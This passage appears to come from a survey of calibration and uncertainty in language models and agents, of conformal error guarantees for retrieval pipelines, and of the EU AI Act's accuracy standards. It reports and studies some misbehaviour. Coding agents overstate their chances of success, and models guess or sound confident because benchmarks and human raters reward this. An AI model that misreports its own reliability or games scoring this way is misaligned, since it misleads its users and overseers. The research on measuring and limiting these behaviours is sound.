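| GPT-5-mini | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.72 |

For GPT-5-mini, a single stated percentage ranked answers better than semantic entropy did, at about a fifth of the cost. Averaging the stated confidence over several samples was better still for every model. The best variant asked the model to list alternative answers, including "none of the above", with percentages that add up to 100, and had an average AUC of 0.83 with five samples. Phrases such as "I'm not very sure" were the least reliable form of stated confidence.

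Repeated sampling can also worsen calibration on easy questions. GPT-5-mini answered about 95% of one set of questions correctly, and its stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 1%. With five samples, the ECE rose to 11%, probably because an occasional odd answer lowered the confidence in correct ones.

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, tested larger models on harder questions, with 50 samples per question. They also corrected a bias in the agreement score, which is too high on average when the same samples are used to choose the most common answer and to measure its share. For example, if two answers each have a 50% chance, the more common one among ten samples has an average share of 62%. The team therefore used half of the samples to choose the answer and the other half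 to measure its share.

This agreement score had a lower ECE than stated confidence in 12 of 15 combinations of model and question set, though many of the errors were still very large. SimpleQA contains short factual questions, and Humanity's Last Exam contains expert-level ones:

| Model and questions | Right answers | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, SimpleQA | 33.6% | 51.5% | 17.9% |
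| Claude Opus 4.6, SimpleQA | 48.2% | 20.3% | 34.5% |
| GPT-5.4, Humanity's Last Exam | 10.1% | 68.0% | 45.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Humanity's Last Exam | 20.5% | 45.6% | 44.0% |

In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), by contrast, Claude Opus 4.6 was right 76% of the time and had an ECE of 6.9%. The prompts differed, but question difficulty probably explains much of the gap, because a model's confidence often falls less than its accuracy as questions get harder. An ECE measured on easy questions is therefore a poor estimate of the ECE on hard ones.

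Earlier studies disagree about whether token probabilities, stated confidence or agreement is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the choice of measurement can change whether stated confidence or token probability looks better, even for the same answers. A developer should therefore compare methods on questions like those the system will receive.

### Agents predicting their own success

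An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Other copies of each model estimated its probability of success, either before the work, based on the task and the existing code, or afterwards, based on the finished change.

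| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate after the work | AUC before | AUC after | AUC after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three were far too confident, and their estimates barely separated successes from failures. Estimates made before attempting the tasks separated them slightly better than those made afterwards, perhaps because a plausible-looking change raises confidence, but with only 100 tasks the differences are not statistically significant.

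The last column gives results for a reviewing agent prompted to look for bugs first. This reduced the ECE from 42% to 30% for GPT and from 37% to 24% for Claude, at about twice the cost. For GPT, it lowered the estimates for successes and failures almost equally, so it added no information about which tasks had failed. Rescaling the original estimates instead reduced the ECE to 1%. But with an AUC of 0.58, the rescaled estimates would still be of little use for deciding which changes a person should check, much like the calibrated model that gave every patient the same risk.

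Some systems multiply the agent's confidence at each step to get a score for the whole task. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) replaced the confidence scores with random numbers and found that the product still detected failures on some benchmarks. Each additional number below 1 makes the product smaller, so the product can end up measuring only how many steps the agent took, and longer attempts often fail more. A new confidence method for agents should therefore detect failures better than a count of the steps does.

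### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations begin in pretraining and persist because of how developers grade models. The first part of the argument compares writing true statements with recognising them. A model that assigns high probability only to valid statements could also serve as a classifier that separates valid statements from errors. Difficulty in classifying therefore implies errors in writing:

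error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in classifying − small corrections

Birthdays follow no pattern a model could learn, so it can only know the ones it saw in training. For such facts, the error rate after pretraining should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. This share is the Good–Turing estimate, used earlier to estimate how many hospital admissions would have an unseen diagnosis.

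Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most benchmarks discourage this. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. On those nine, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question's instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's probability of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

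p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points. For t = 0.75 it is 3, although the paper prints 2.

Suppose two models both answer the same 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, the first outputs "I don't know", while the second guesses and gets 4 right. Ordinary grading, which gives one point per correct answer and no penalty for wrong ones, scores the second model higher, 64 to 60. If each wrong answer instead loses 3 points, the first model still scores 60 and the second scores 64 − 36 × 3 = −44.

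The scoring rule is sound, but the argument does not establish how much of the problem comes from benchmarks. It shows which behaviour would maximise a score but does not test whether changing the grading reduces hallucinations. Human preferences may matter too. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that people who rate answers often prefer confident, fluent ones, and reinforcement learning can pass this preference on to the model. New benchmark rules would not remove this incentive to sound confident.

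Other researchers consider hallucination unavoidable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program could avoid hallucination by answering from a fixed database and otherwise saying "I don't know". Both positions can be true if "I don't know" does not count as an error, but a program like this would be much less useful than a chatbot.

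The rule also treats every response as right, wrong or "I don't know". These categories fit a short answer, such as a person's birthday, better than a biography with one wrong date. The rule also works only if the model's confidence is informative. Even with a high threshold, the coding agents above would have attempted many tasks that they failed.

### Errors that a model repeats

Agreement among samples cannot reveal an error that appears in every sample. For example, on SimpleQA, Claude Opus 4.6's most common answer to a question made up an average of 83.5% of its samples but was right only 48.2% of the time.

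Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied these errors separately. They counted an error as self-consistent if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the model's original wrong answer. They then tested how well several methods could distinguish each type of error from correct answers. These are average AUCs for four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on two sets of questions:

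| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Probe plus a second model's activations | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Among methods that needed no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting errors that varied across samples, but it did slightly worse than chance on errors the model repeated. This is because a repeated error has zero entropy, while some correct answers come with a few stray samples and so appear less certain.

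Larger models made far fewer errors that varied across samples than smaller models did, but about as many or slightly more self-consistent errors, in which the model repeats the same wrong answer. The errors that remain in better models may therefore be harder to catch by resampling.

A second model helps because different models often repeat different errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues fed the first model's answer into a second model, trained a probe on the second model's activations, and combined it with the first model's probe. The probes performed worse when trained on one set of questions and tested on the other, so a developer would still need labelled answers from the intended use.

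Farquhar and colleagues state that semantic entropy targets only arbitrary errors, not falsehoods learned from training data or systematic mistakes in reasoning. To catch these other errors, a system needs evidence from outside the model, such as a reliable document or a program that checks the calculation.

### When another model marks the answers

To evaluate a confidence score, researchers need to know which answers were right. Checking thousands of open-ended answers by hand is slow, so they often use another language model as a judge. Wang and Zhang's comparison used GPT-5.1 to mark the open-ended answers against reference answers.

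Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and the judge accepts 95% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. The measured accuracy is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 65%. The judge's mistakes also lower the measured AUC of a good confidence score. If the mistakes are unrelated to the score, a true AUC of 0.80 will be measured as about 0.74, a drop as large as many of the differences between methods in these studies.

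Related mistakes can instead make a poor score look good. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) found that answer length biases both the marking and the uncertainty scores. For example, if a marking method wrongly rejects long answers more often, a score that is lower for long answers will seem to detect errors. The paper recommends model judges over older methods that compare wording, though it notes that judges have biases too.

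Judges are also inconsistent. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) found that the same judge model can give different verdicts when the prompt changes. It also found mistakes in the reference answers of TriviaQA, one of the most common test sets.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct the measured accuracy using a sample that people have labelled. The sample provides estimates of how often the judge accepts right and wrong answers. In the example, the correction is

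(0.65 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 60%

Their confidence intervals include the uncertainty from both the test data and the human-labelled sample.

This correction can fail when researchers reuse it for another model. Suppose a second model is right 56% of the time, but its wrong answers are more convincing and the judge accepts 30% of them. Its measured accuracy is 66.4%, and the first model's correction changes this to 62%, so the worse model appears better. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows such a reversal on real test data. To compare models, researchers therefore need human-labelled answers from each one, or evidence that the judge makes the same mistakes on all of them.

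## Limiting the error rate of a multi-step language-model pipeline

Confidence scores help find wrong answers, but they do not limit how many reach the user. A limit is harder to set when a system works in several steps, because each step can fail. For example, a system that answers questions from a collection of documents may retrieve documents that seem relevant, use a language model to draft an answer from them, filter out doubtful claims, and send some questions to a person instead. Engineers call the first two steps retrieval-augmented generation.

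### Removing doubtful claims

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, used conformal prediction to set the filter's threshold. A language model splits the draft into separate claims, each claim gets a confidence score, and the filter keeps the claims that score above the threshold. The developer sets the threshold in three steps:

1. Let the system draft answers to n calibration questions, and have people mark every claim as right or wrong.
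2. For each question, record the highest score of any wrong claim. A threshold at that score would have removed all the wrong claims.
3. Sort the n recorded scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, with k calculated as in split conformal prediction.

With 99 questions and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.7. If a new draft has four claims scoring 0.95, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, the filter removes the last two. By the same argument about ranks as for the prostate biopsies, the probability that all the remaining claims are correct is at least 90%.

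Mohri and Hashimoto tested this on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three collections and checked the claims by hand. They scored each claim mainly by how often five further answers to the same question supported it. For short biographies, the share of answers without a wrong claim rose from about 25% to about 80%, but the filter removed about half of the claims. For questions typed into Google, the share rose by about 15 percentage points, and the filter removed a quarter of the claims. For maths problems, the share also rose by about 15 points, and the filter removed only a tenth of the claims.

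The filter cannot correct a claim or add a missing one. In one maths problem, GPT-4 had to add three terms and got one of them wrong. The filter removed that step, so the user received a partial solution. It also removed the whole biography of a Colombian high jumper, leaving only a statement of uncertainty. The guarantee counts an empty answer like this as correct because it contains no wrong claims.

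### Tests on retrieval systems

Empty answers become common when the target is high. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, tested a system in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna could search up to three times before answering. They used 60 questions from each of three collections and repeatedly split them into 30 for calibration and 30 for testing. An answer is fully supported if every claim left in it is supported:

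| Questions | Fully supported without filter | Non-empty at 90% target | Of these, fully supported | Non-empty at 95% target | Of these, fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 81% | 80% | 89% | 36% | 95% |
| Natural Questions | 65% | 51% | 85% | 17% | 89% |
| TriviaQA | 85% | 74% | 89% | 51% | 96% |

For every 100 questions in Natural Questions, the 95% target reduced answers with an unsupported claim from 35 to about 2. But it also reduced fully supported answers from 65 to about 15 and left 83 questions unanswered.

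The small calibration set probably explains part of this loss. With 30 questions and a 95% target, k is 30, so the threshold is the highest score of any unsupported claim in the calibration set. A single unsupported claim with a very high score can therefore leave most answers empty.

The scores were also poor at separating right claims from wrong ones. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) reports an earlier test of GPT-4o-mini in which 96% of filtered answers to Natural Questions met the required condition, against a target of 95%. However, 90% of the answers were empty, and only 72% of the rest were fully supported. With a target of 80%, 70% of the non-empty answers were fully supported, so the stricter filter removed good and bad answers at almost the same rate. The filter scored each claim by how similar its text was to a relevant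 document, and a claim with the wrong date can be nearly as similar as one with the right date.

In both studies, the model that wrote the answers also judged whether the claims were supported. The guarantee therefore covers agreement with the model's judgments, so an unsupported claim that the model wrote and then judged to be supported would count as a success.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, also found many empty answers at high targets. Larger scoring models did not reliably help. Scores from a small model trained to check whether a text supports a statement matched or beat language models' confidence scores, using less than a hundredth of the computation.

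### Limiting the average loss

Conformal factuality treats an answer with one wrong claim the same as an answer with ten. Conformal risk control (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) can distinguish them. It limits the average of any loss that has a known maximum and never rises as the filter gets stricter. One such loss is the number of wrong claims left in the answer divided by the number of claims in the draft.

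Let λ be the strictness of the filter, R̂(λ) the average loss on the n calibration questions, B the largest possible loss and α the limit on the average loss. The developer chooses the smallest λ for which

n/(n + 1) × R̂(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

With 999 calibration questions, a loss between 0 and 1 and a limit of 5%, this becomes

0.999 × R̂(λ) + 0.001 ≤ 0.05

The average loss on the calibration questions may therefore be at most 4.905%, a total of 49. This limit allows for the worst case, in which the next question has a loss of 1 and the total for all 1,000 questions is at most 50, or 5% on average. Under exchangeability, each of the 1,000 questions was equally likely to be the new one, so the new question's expected loss is also at most 5%. With only 99 calibration questions, their total loss could be at most 4.

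The method does not work directly for the share of remaining claims that are wrong, because a stricter filter can raise that share. For example, if an answer has four right claims and one wrong one, removing two of the right ones raises the share from 20% to 33%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the formula can miss its limit by almost any amount for losses that can rise as the filter gets stricter.

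Two 2026 papers, *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* and *Conformal Policy Control* (by Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues), extend conformal risk control to non-monotonic losses. Both require the calibration procedure to be stable, meaning that changing a single calibration example has little effect on the result. In a test on medical questions, Prinster and colleagues' version controlled the share of false claims more tightly than existing methods and kept more of the true claims.

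### Testing each setting

The 5% limit applies to the average over possible calibration sets, as the coverage guarantee did for the biopsies. Angelopoulos and colleagues used conformal risk control to limit the share of a polyp's pixels that a model missed in images of the gut. The limit was 10%, and the share missed averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits of the data, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results were roughly normally distributed, about 45% of the splits exceeded the limit.

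Learn then Test limits the probability of such an unlucky calibration set. It treats the choice of settings as a series of hypothesis tests. A setting can combine several choices, such as how many documents to retrieve, how strict the filter is and when to involve a person. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, describe the procedure:

1. List the candidate settings.
2. For each one, assume that its true risk is above the limit α.
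3. Calculate a p-value, which limits the probability of a calibration result this good if that assumption were true.
4. Accept the settings whose p-values are low enough, after correcting for the number of tests.

*Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) gives a simple p-value based on Hoeffding's inequality. For a loss between 0 and 1 and an observed average R̂ below α, it is

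p = exp(−2n(α − R̂)²)

The simplest correction divides the permitted error probability δ by the number of settings, as in the example of the company that tried 20 versions of an eye-screening program. The developer can instead test the settings in a fixed order, starting with the one that seems safest, and stop at the first failure. Each test can then use the full δ, but the developer has to choose the order without looking at the calibration data.

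In either case, the probability that any accepted setting has a true risk above α is at most δ. The developer can therefore choose the accepted setting at which the pipeline answers the most questions, without further correction.

Suppose that each of the 999 calibration answers is simply right or wrong. The table uses exact binomial p-values for Learn then Test, with δ = 10%:

| Method | Wrong answers allowed | Chance that the true error rate exceeds 5% |
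|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | 49 | About 48% |
| Learn then Test, fixed order | 40 | At most 10% |
| Learn then Test, 20 settings with divided δ | 32 | At most 10% |

With Hoeffding's p-value, the fixed-order test would allow only 16 wrong answers on the 999 questions. If δ were divided among 20 settings, a setting would fail the test even with no wrong answers.

Huang (2026), in *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, compared the two kinds of guarantee on medical images. The methods had to keep the average loss among the worst cases within a limit for at least 80% of calibration sets. A method designed to meet the limit with high probability achieved this. A version of conformal risk control exceeded the limit too often, which is consistent with the theory because it guarantees the limit only on average.

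### Adding up the stages

Suppose that retrieval, drafting and filtering each fail on at most 5% of questions. The union bound limits the probability that at least one of them fails to the sum of the three:

Pr(any stage fails) ≤ 5% + 5% + 5% = 15%

This limit holds however the failures are related. If no two stages fail on the same question, the total can reach 15%. It is at most 14.3% (1 − 0.95³) if the failures are independent, and at most 5% if all three stages always fail together. To guarantee a 5% limit for the whole system with this method, the developer would have to limit each stage's error rate to about 1.7%.

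Confidence also falls when guarantees are combined. If each of the three limits holds with 90% confidence, the union bound gives only 70% confidence that all three hold.

Each stage's limit must also hold for the inputs that stage receives in the real system. Chen and colleagues gave their models reference texts that contained the needed information so that they could study the filter separately. A drafting step that fails on 5% of questions under those conditions could fail more often with documents from an imperfect search.

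Calibrating the whole pipeline avoids these problems. The developer runs the complete system on labelled questions, counts the wrong final answers and applies conformal risk control or Learn then Test to that count. Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, all three stages fail on the same 30, and each stage also fails alone on another 20. Each stage fails on 5% of the questions, but only 90 questions (9%) have a failure at any stage. The number of wrong final answers may be lower still, because the filter can remove a false claim that came from a wrong document.

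*PASC* (2026) calibrates the stages jointly in another way. For each calibration case, it takes the largest nonconformity score from any stage, then runs conformal prediction on these maximum scores. A threshold high enough for a case's largest score is also high enough for its scores at the other stages, so one guarantee covers every stage.

Multiplying the confidence scores of individual steps can give the wrong probability of success for the whole task, because the steps may depend on each other. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two steps that depend on the same coin toss. If both steps succeed only on heads, the task succeeds half the time, but if one succeeds only on heads and the other only on tails, the task always fails. A calibrated score for each step would be 50% in both cases, so the product would be 25%, which is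 too low in the first case and too high in the second.

Limits on the error rates of single steps quickly become useless for long tasks. If each of 50 steps fails at most 5% of the time, the union bound on the task's failure rate is 250%. Guaranteeing a 5% limit for the whole task this way would require a limit of 0.1% per step. By the rule of three, showing that with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 error-free examples of each step.

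### Replacing a component

The disadvantage of calibrating the whole pipeline is that the guarantee covers only that combination of components. A new language model writes drafts with different claims, so people have to label those claims and the developer has to set a new threshold. The questions and reference answers can stay the same, unless the developer has used them to choose between versions.

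Chen and colleagues set the threshold using claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to answers from Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model. The share of answers without a false claim fell below the target, especially for maths problems and at high targets. Some scoring methods still met the target, but they removed many more true claims.

Even when each stage has its own guarantee, changing one stage can invalidate the guarantees for that stage and all later ones. For example, if the developer replaces the search engine, the drafting model receives different documents, so its old error rate may no longer apply. A new threshold for involving a person is much easier to check, because the developer can recalculate the results from stored answers and scores. With Learn then Test, the developer can skip this recalculation if the new threshold was among the accepted settings.

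### Passing cases to a person

A system can have a low error rate over all questions but a high error rate among those it answers itself. If it answers 100 of 1,000 questions and gets 20 wrong, its errors affect 2% of all questions but 20% of its own answers. The usual conformal guarantee limits only the error rate over all questions. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) uses conformal prediction to decide when a group of debating models may act without a person, and acknowledges that it has no guarantee for the error rate among the cases acted on.

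Learn then Test can limit the error rate among answered questions, because it doesn't require the loss to fall steadily as the system abstains more. But only answered questions provide evidence about this rate. If the system answers 200 of the calibration questions, at most 5 of those answers can be wrong for the developer to show an error rate below 5% with 90% confidence. The error rate of the complete service also depends on how often the person who answers the remaining questions is wrong, and those questions are likely to be harder.

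The system could also pass a question to a stronger model. Huang describes a method that uses a small model's decision only when it is likely to match the large model's. This limits disagreement with the large model but does not correct the large model's own errors.

A system that can search repeatedly also needs a rule for when to stop. If it checks after each search whether its answer is good enough, it has several chances to stop on a wrong answer. *Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2026) therefore divides the permitted error rate among the turns. A developer with a 5% limit could allow 2% for stopping after the first search, 2% after the second and 1% after the third. In tests on question answering, the method reached its target coverage with fewer turns and smaller prediction sets.

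### When the system changes its own data

The steps of one task are not exchangeable, because each depends on what happened before. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small language models that call software tools. After a failed call and its error message appeared in the record, the models wrote the exact same call again in 19% of cases, compared with 0% before the failure. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) found that agents can do worse with a tool that keeps returning misleading results than with no tool feedback.

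If a developer counts each complete task as one calibration example, a guarantee can hold however the steps within a task depend on each other, as long as new tasks resemble the calibration tasks. Rehman and Yeh do this when they calibrate the filter after all searches have finished. The method is simple, but each calibration example requires a new labelled task.

The guarantee no longer applies when the questions or documents change after calibration. Users may move on to harder problems once the system handles the easy ones, or the document collection may fill up with misleading material. Chen and colleagues simulated plausible errors by replacing some of the true claims in test answers with convincing false ones, and the filter missed its target by a wide margin. Adding enough similar false claims to the calibration data restored the guarantee but left many more answers empty. This repair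 also requires the developer to guess how common the errors will be.

Feedback causes another problem when the developer retrains the model on users' ratings. The new version gives different answers, which attract different ratings and change the next round of training data. Prinster and colleagues handle this by reweighting data from an older version that is known to be safe. If the old version gives an answer with 2% probability and the new one with 10%, that answer counts five times when the developer estimates the new version's risk. A hospital would have had to estimate such weights for the sepsis model, but here the developer can calculate them from the two versions' probabilities.

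The method also limits how much more likely the new version can make any answer than the old version did. It chooses this limit from the calibration data, so the new version departs from the old one only as far as the data support. This works well for changes that the developer makes, but it assumes that users' questions stay the same. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) adds that the guarantee requires exact weights and holds only on average.

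If the questions themselves change, the adaptive methods and alarms from the sepsis example can still be used, provided someone regularly checks a random sample of answers. User complaints would not be enough, because users don't notice every error.

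## Accuracy requirements in the EU AI Act and its technical standards

In most of the cases so far, the developers or researchers chose the error limit themselves. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires systems it classes as high-risk to be accurate, but does not specify how accurate they must be. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as choosing job applicants, assessing who can repay a loan, or identifying people by their faces. Others are high-risk because they are safety components of products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts.

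### What the provider must show

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout its life. Robustness here means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, which is much broader than the stability under small input changes that the verification tools measured.

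Article 15 requires the provider, usually the company that develops and sells the system, to state the system's level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also cover any foreseeable circumstances that could change the accuracy and, where appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups of people. Neither article requires a confidence interval, whereas the FDA requires one for eye-screening software.

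Article 9 requires the provider to identify risks, reduce them, and judge the remaining risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. The provider must also test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. Setting the thresholds before testing matters because a provider that chose them after seeing the results could always pass. The IDx-DR trial fixed its thresholds in advance for the same reason.

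For most of the listed uses, including hiring and credit, the provider checks its own system and signs a declaration of compliance. A bank could therefore buy a credit-scoring system whose accuracy figures nobody outside the provider has examined. An outside certifier, called a notified body, takes part when other EU rules already require one for the product. It also assesses biometric systems, unless the provider has followed the relevant European standards and chooses to do the check itself. National authorities can later demand the technical documentation and order the provider to correct or withdraw the system.

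These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for products. An amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them, partly because the technical standards were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

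### How a standard creates a presumption

Engineers need more detail than a word like "appropriate" provides, so the EU leaves that detail to harmonised standards. The European Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them, and their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts them. The Commission then reviews each finished standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

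From then on, the law presumes that a system that follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission explains that this shifts the burden of proof to any authority that doubts the system's compliance. Following a standard is voluntary, but a provider that uses its own methods has to justify them.

The presumption applies only to what a standard covers. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the first standard for the AI Act, which covers quality management, meaning how a company organises its development, testing and record-keeping. The standard took legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Following it therefore gives a company no presumption that its product is accurate enough.

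### The missing accuracy standard

The accuracy standard has been delayed. The European Commission's *Draft Standardisation Request* (2022) dates from December 2022, well before the Act was final. The formal request followed in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. That month, Euronews (2025) reported that the standards bodies expected some of the work to run into 2026. The Commission then set a new deadline, which the standards bodies missed. The Parliament's timeline gives this deadline as August 2025, but slides from the Council of the EU give August 2026, which is more plausible for a request renewed in mid-2025.

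JTC 21 first planned to cover accuracy and robustness together in a draft called prEN 18229-2 ("prEN" marks a European standard still in preparation). The Serbian standards institute's catalogue entry *AI trustworthiness framework* describes high-level requirements for all sectors and a method for adapting them to particular uses. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported that the working group had dealt with the last objections at the end of January and was about to send the text to the Commission.

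The committee then split the document. By July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed Part 2 as a standard on transparency. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards body, lists accuracy as Part 4 and robustness as Part 5, both new projects begun on 4 August 2026. DIN still shows Part 2 under its old title, above a summary that mentions only transparency, so anyone searching for the accuracy standard can easily find the wrong document.

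According to the published summary in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, Part 4 provides terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for systems in any sector, but the summary does not specify any metric or limit.

| Subject | Document | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited in the Official Journal, October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Public enquiry, May 2026 |
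| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Public enquiry, May 2026 |
| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | Project begun August 2026 |
| Robustness | prEN 18229-5 | Project begun August 2026 |

The drafts on logging and risk management reached public enquiry, where national standards bodies comment and vote on a draft, well before the draft on accuracy. The logging draft is listed in iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework*. The risk management draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), bears on Article 9. ETUC's summary of it mentions methods for deciding whether a provider's measures reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

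The quality management standard gives some idea of how long the remaining steps take. Its enquiry closed at the end of January 2026 with 1,288 comments, and the draft failed the vote. The final version was cited in the Official Journal eight and a half months later. If the accuracy standard took equally long, its enquiry would have to close by mid-March 2027 for it to be cited before 2 December 2027, when the accuracy duty will apply whether or not the standard is finished.

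In October 2025 the standards bodies took emergency measures, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a draft that passed its enquiry could skip the final vote. Comments from the enquiry would then not be addressed until the next edition. This saves months, but errors that reviewers find could stay in a standard that already has legal effect. It also leaves more of the drafting to fewer people. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

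### A standard for uncertainty estimates

While an accuracy standard would concern how often an AI system is right, a separate international project, ISO/IEC TS 25223, concerns how a system should estimate its own uncertainty. The proposal BSI published for comment covers the whole life of an AI system. According to the proposal, good uncertainty estimates would help people monitor a system in use, because training data often cannot represent every situation it will meet. The proposal also calls for criteria that an outsider could verify objectively.

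The plan closely follows a German document, DIN's *Uncertainty quantification in machine learning* (2024), also known as DIN SPEC 92005:

| Clause | Planned for ISO/IEC TS 25223 | DIN SPEC 92005 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Terminology | Terms and definitions |
| 4 | Important aspects of uncertainty quantification | Uncertainties in machine learning |
| 5 | Selected applications | Applications, such as runtime monitoring and out-of-distribution detection |
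| 6 | Approaches and their characteristics | Approaches and their properties |
| 7 | Guidance and requirements | Requirements and recommendations |
| Annexes | Explanations and example uses | Noise and lack of knowledge; calibration measures; example uses |

The German document came out in March 2024, five months before the international project started. It appears to be the template for the project, since the two have nearly the same title and the same order of clauses, although the project's proposal does not list it among related standards.

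The requirements clause of DIN SPEC 92005 has separate headings for statistical confidence, calibration and overconfidence, and others for how well people can understand the estimates and how the rest of the system uses them. One of the specification's two worked examples is a drone that combines several sensors to find its landing pad, weighting them by uncertainty as the runway system's Kalman filter does. The other is traffic sign recognition, where a separate component called an uncertainty wrapper uses outside information about the conditions to estimate how reliable the network's answer is. The wrapper could lower the confidence in rain even if the network's own score stayed high.

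According to the Serbian standards institute's catalogue, the project entered the ISO/IEC work programme on 6 August 2024 at stage 20.00, the code for a newly registered project. Even the finished standard would not give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act unless the European bodies adopted it and the Commission cited it. Its subject would still be relevant to Article 15, because a provider that declares an accuracy figure needs some way to detect inputs to which that figure does not apply.

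### Functional safety and measurement institutes

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly, such as one that stops a press when a hand gets too close. Engineers in this field are used to numerical limits. Their main standard, IEC 61508, sorts continuously running safety functions into four levels. The least strict level requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and the strictest requires fewer than one per 100 million hours.

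Those limits cover random hardware failures. For design mistakes, including those in software, IEC 61508 mostly prescribes how to develop the system, as aviation guidelines do. Neither approach suits a trained network well. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, therefore sorts AI technologies into those for which existing safety standards suffice, those for which additional methods can close the gap, and those for which no known methods can. It is a technical report, so it contains no requirements. The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series will add them, but Portail Qualité's July 2026 list shows it as still under development.

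The United States has no counterpart to Article 15. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is voluntary and divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. It recommends reporting performance with its uncertainty, which goes further than the wording of the EU law, but it lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. NIST added a profile for generative AI in July 2024.

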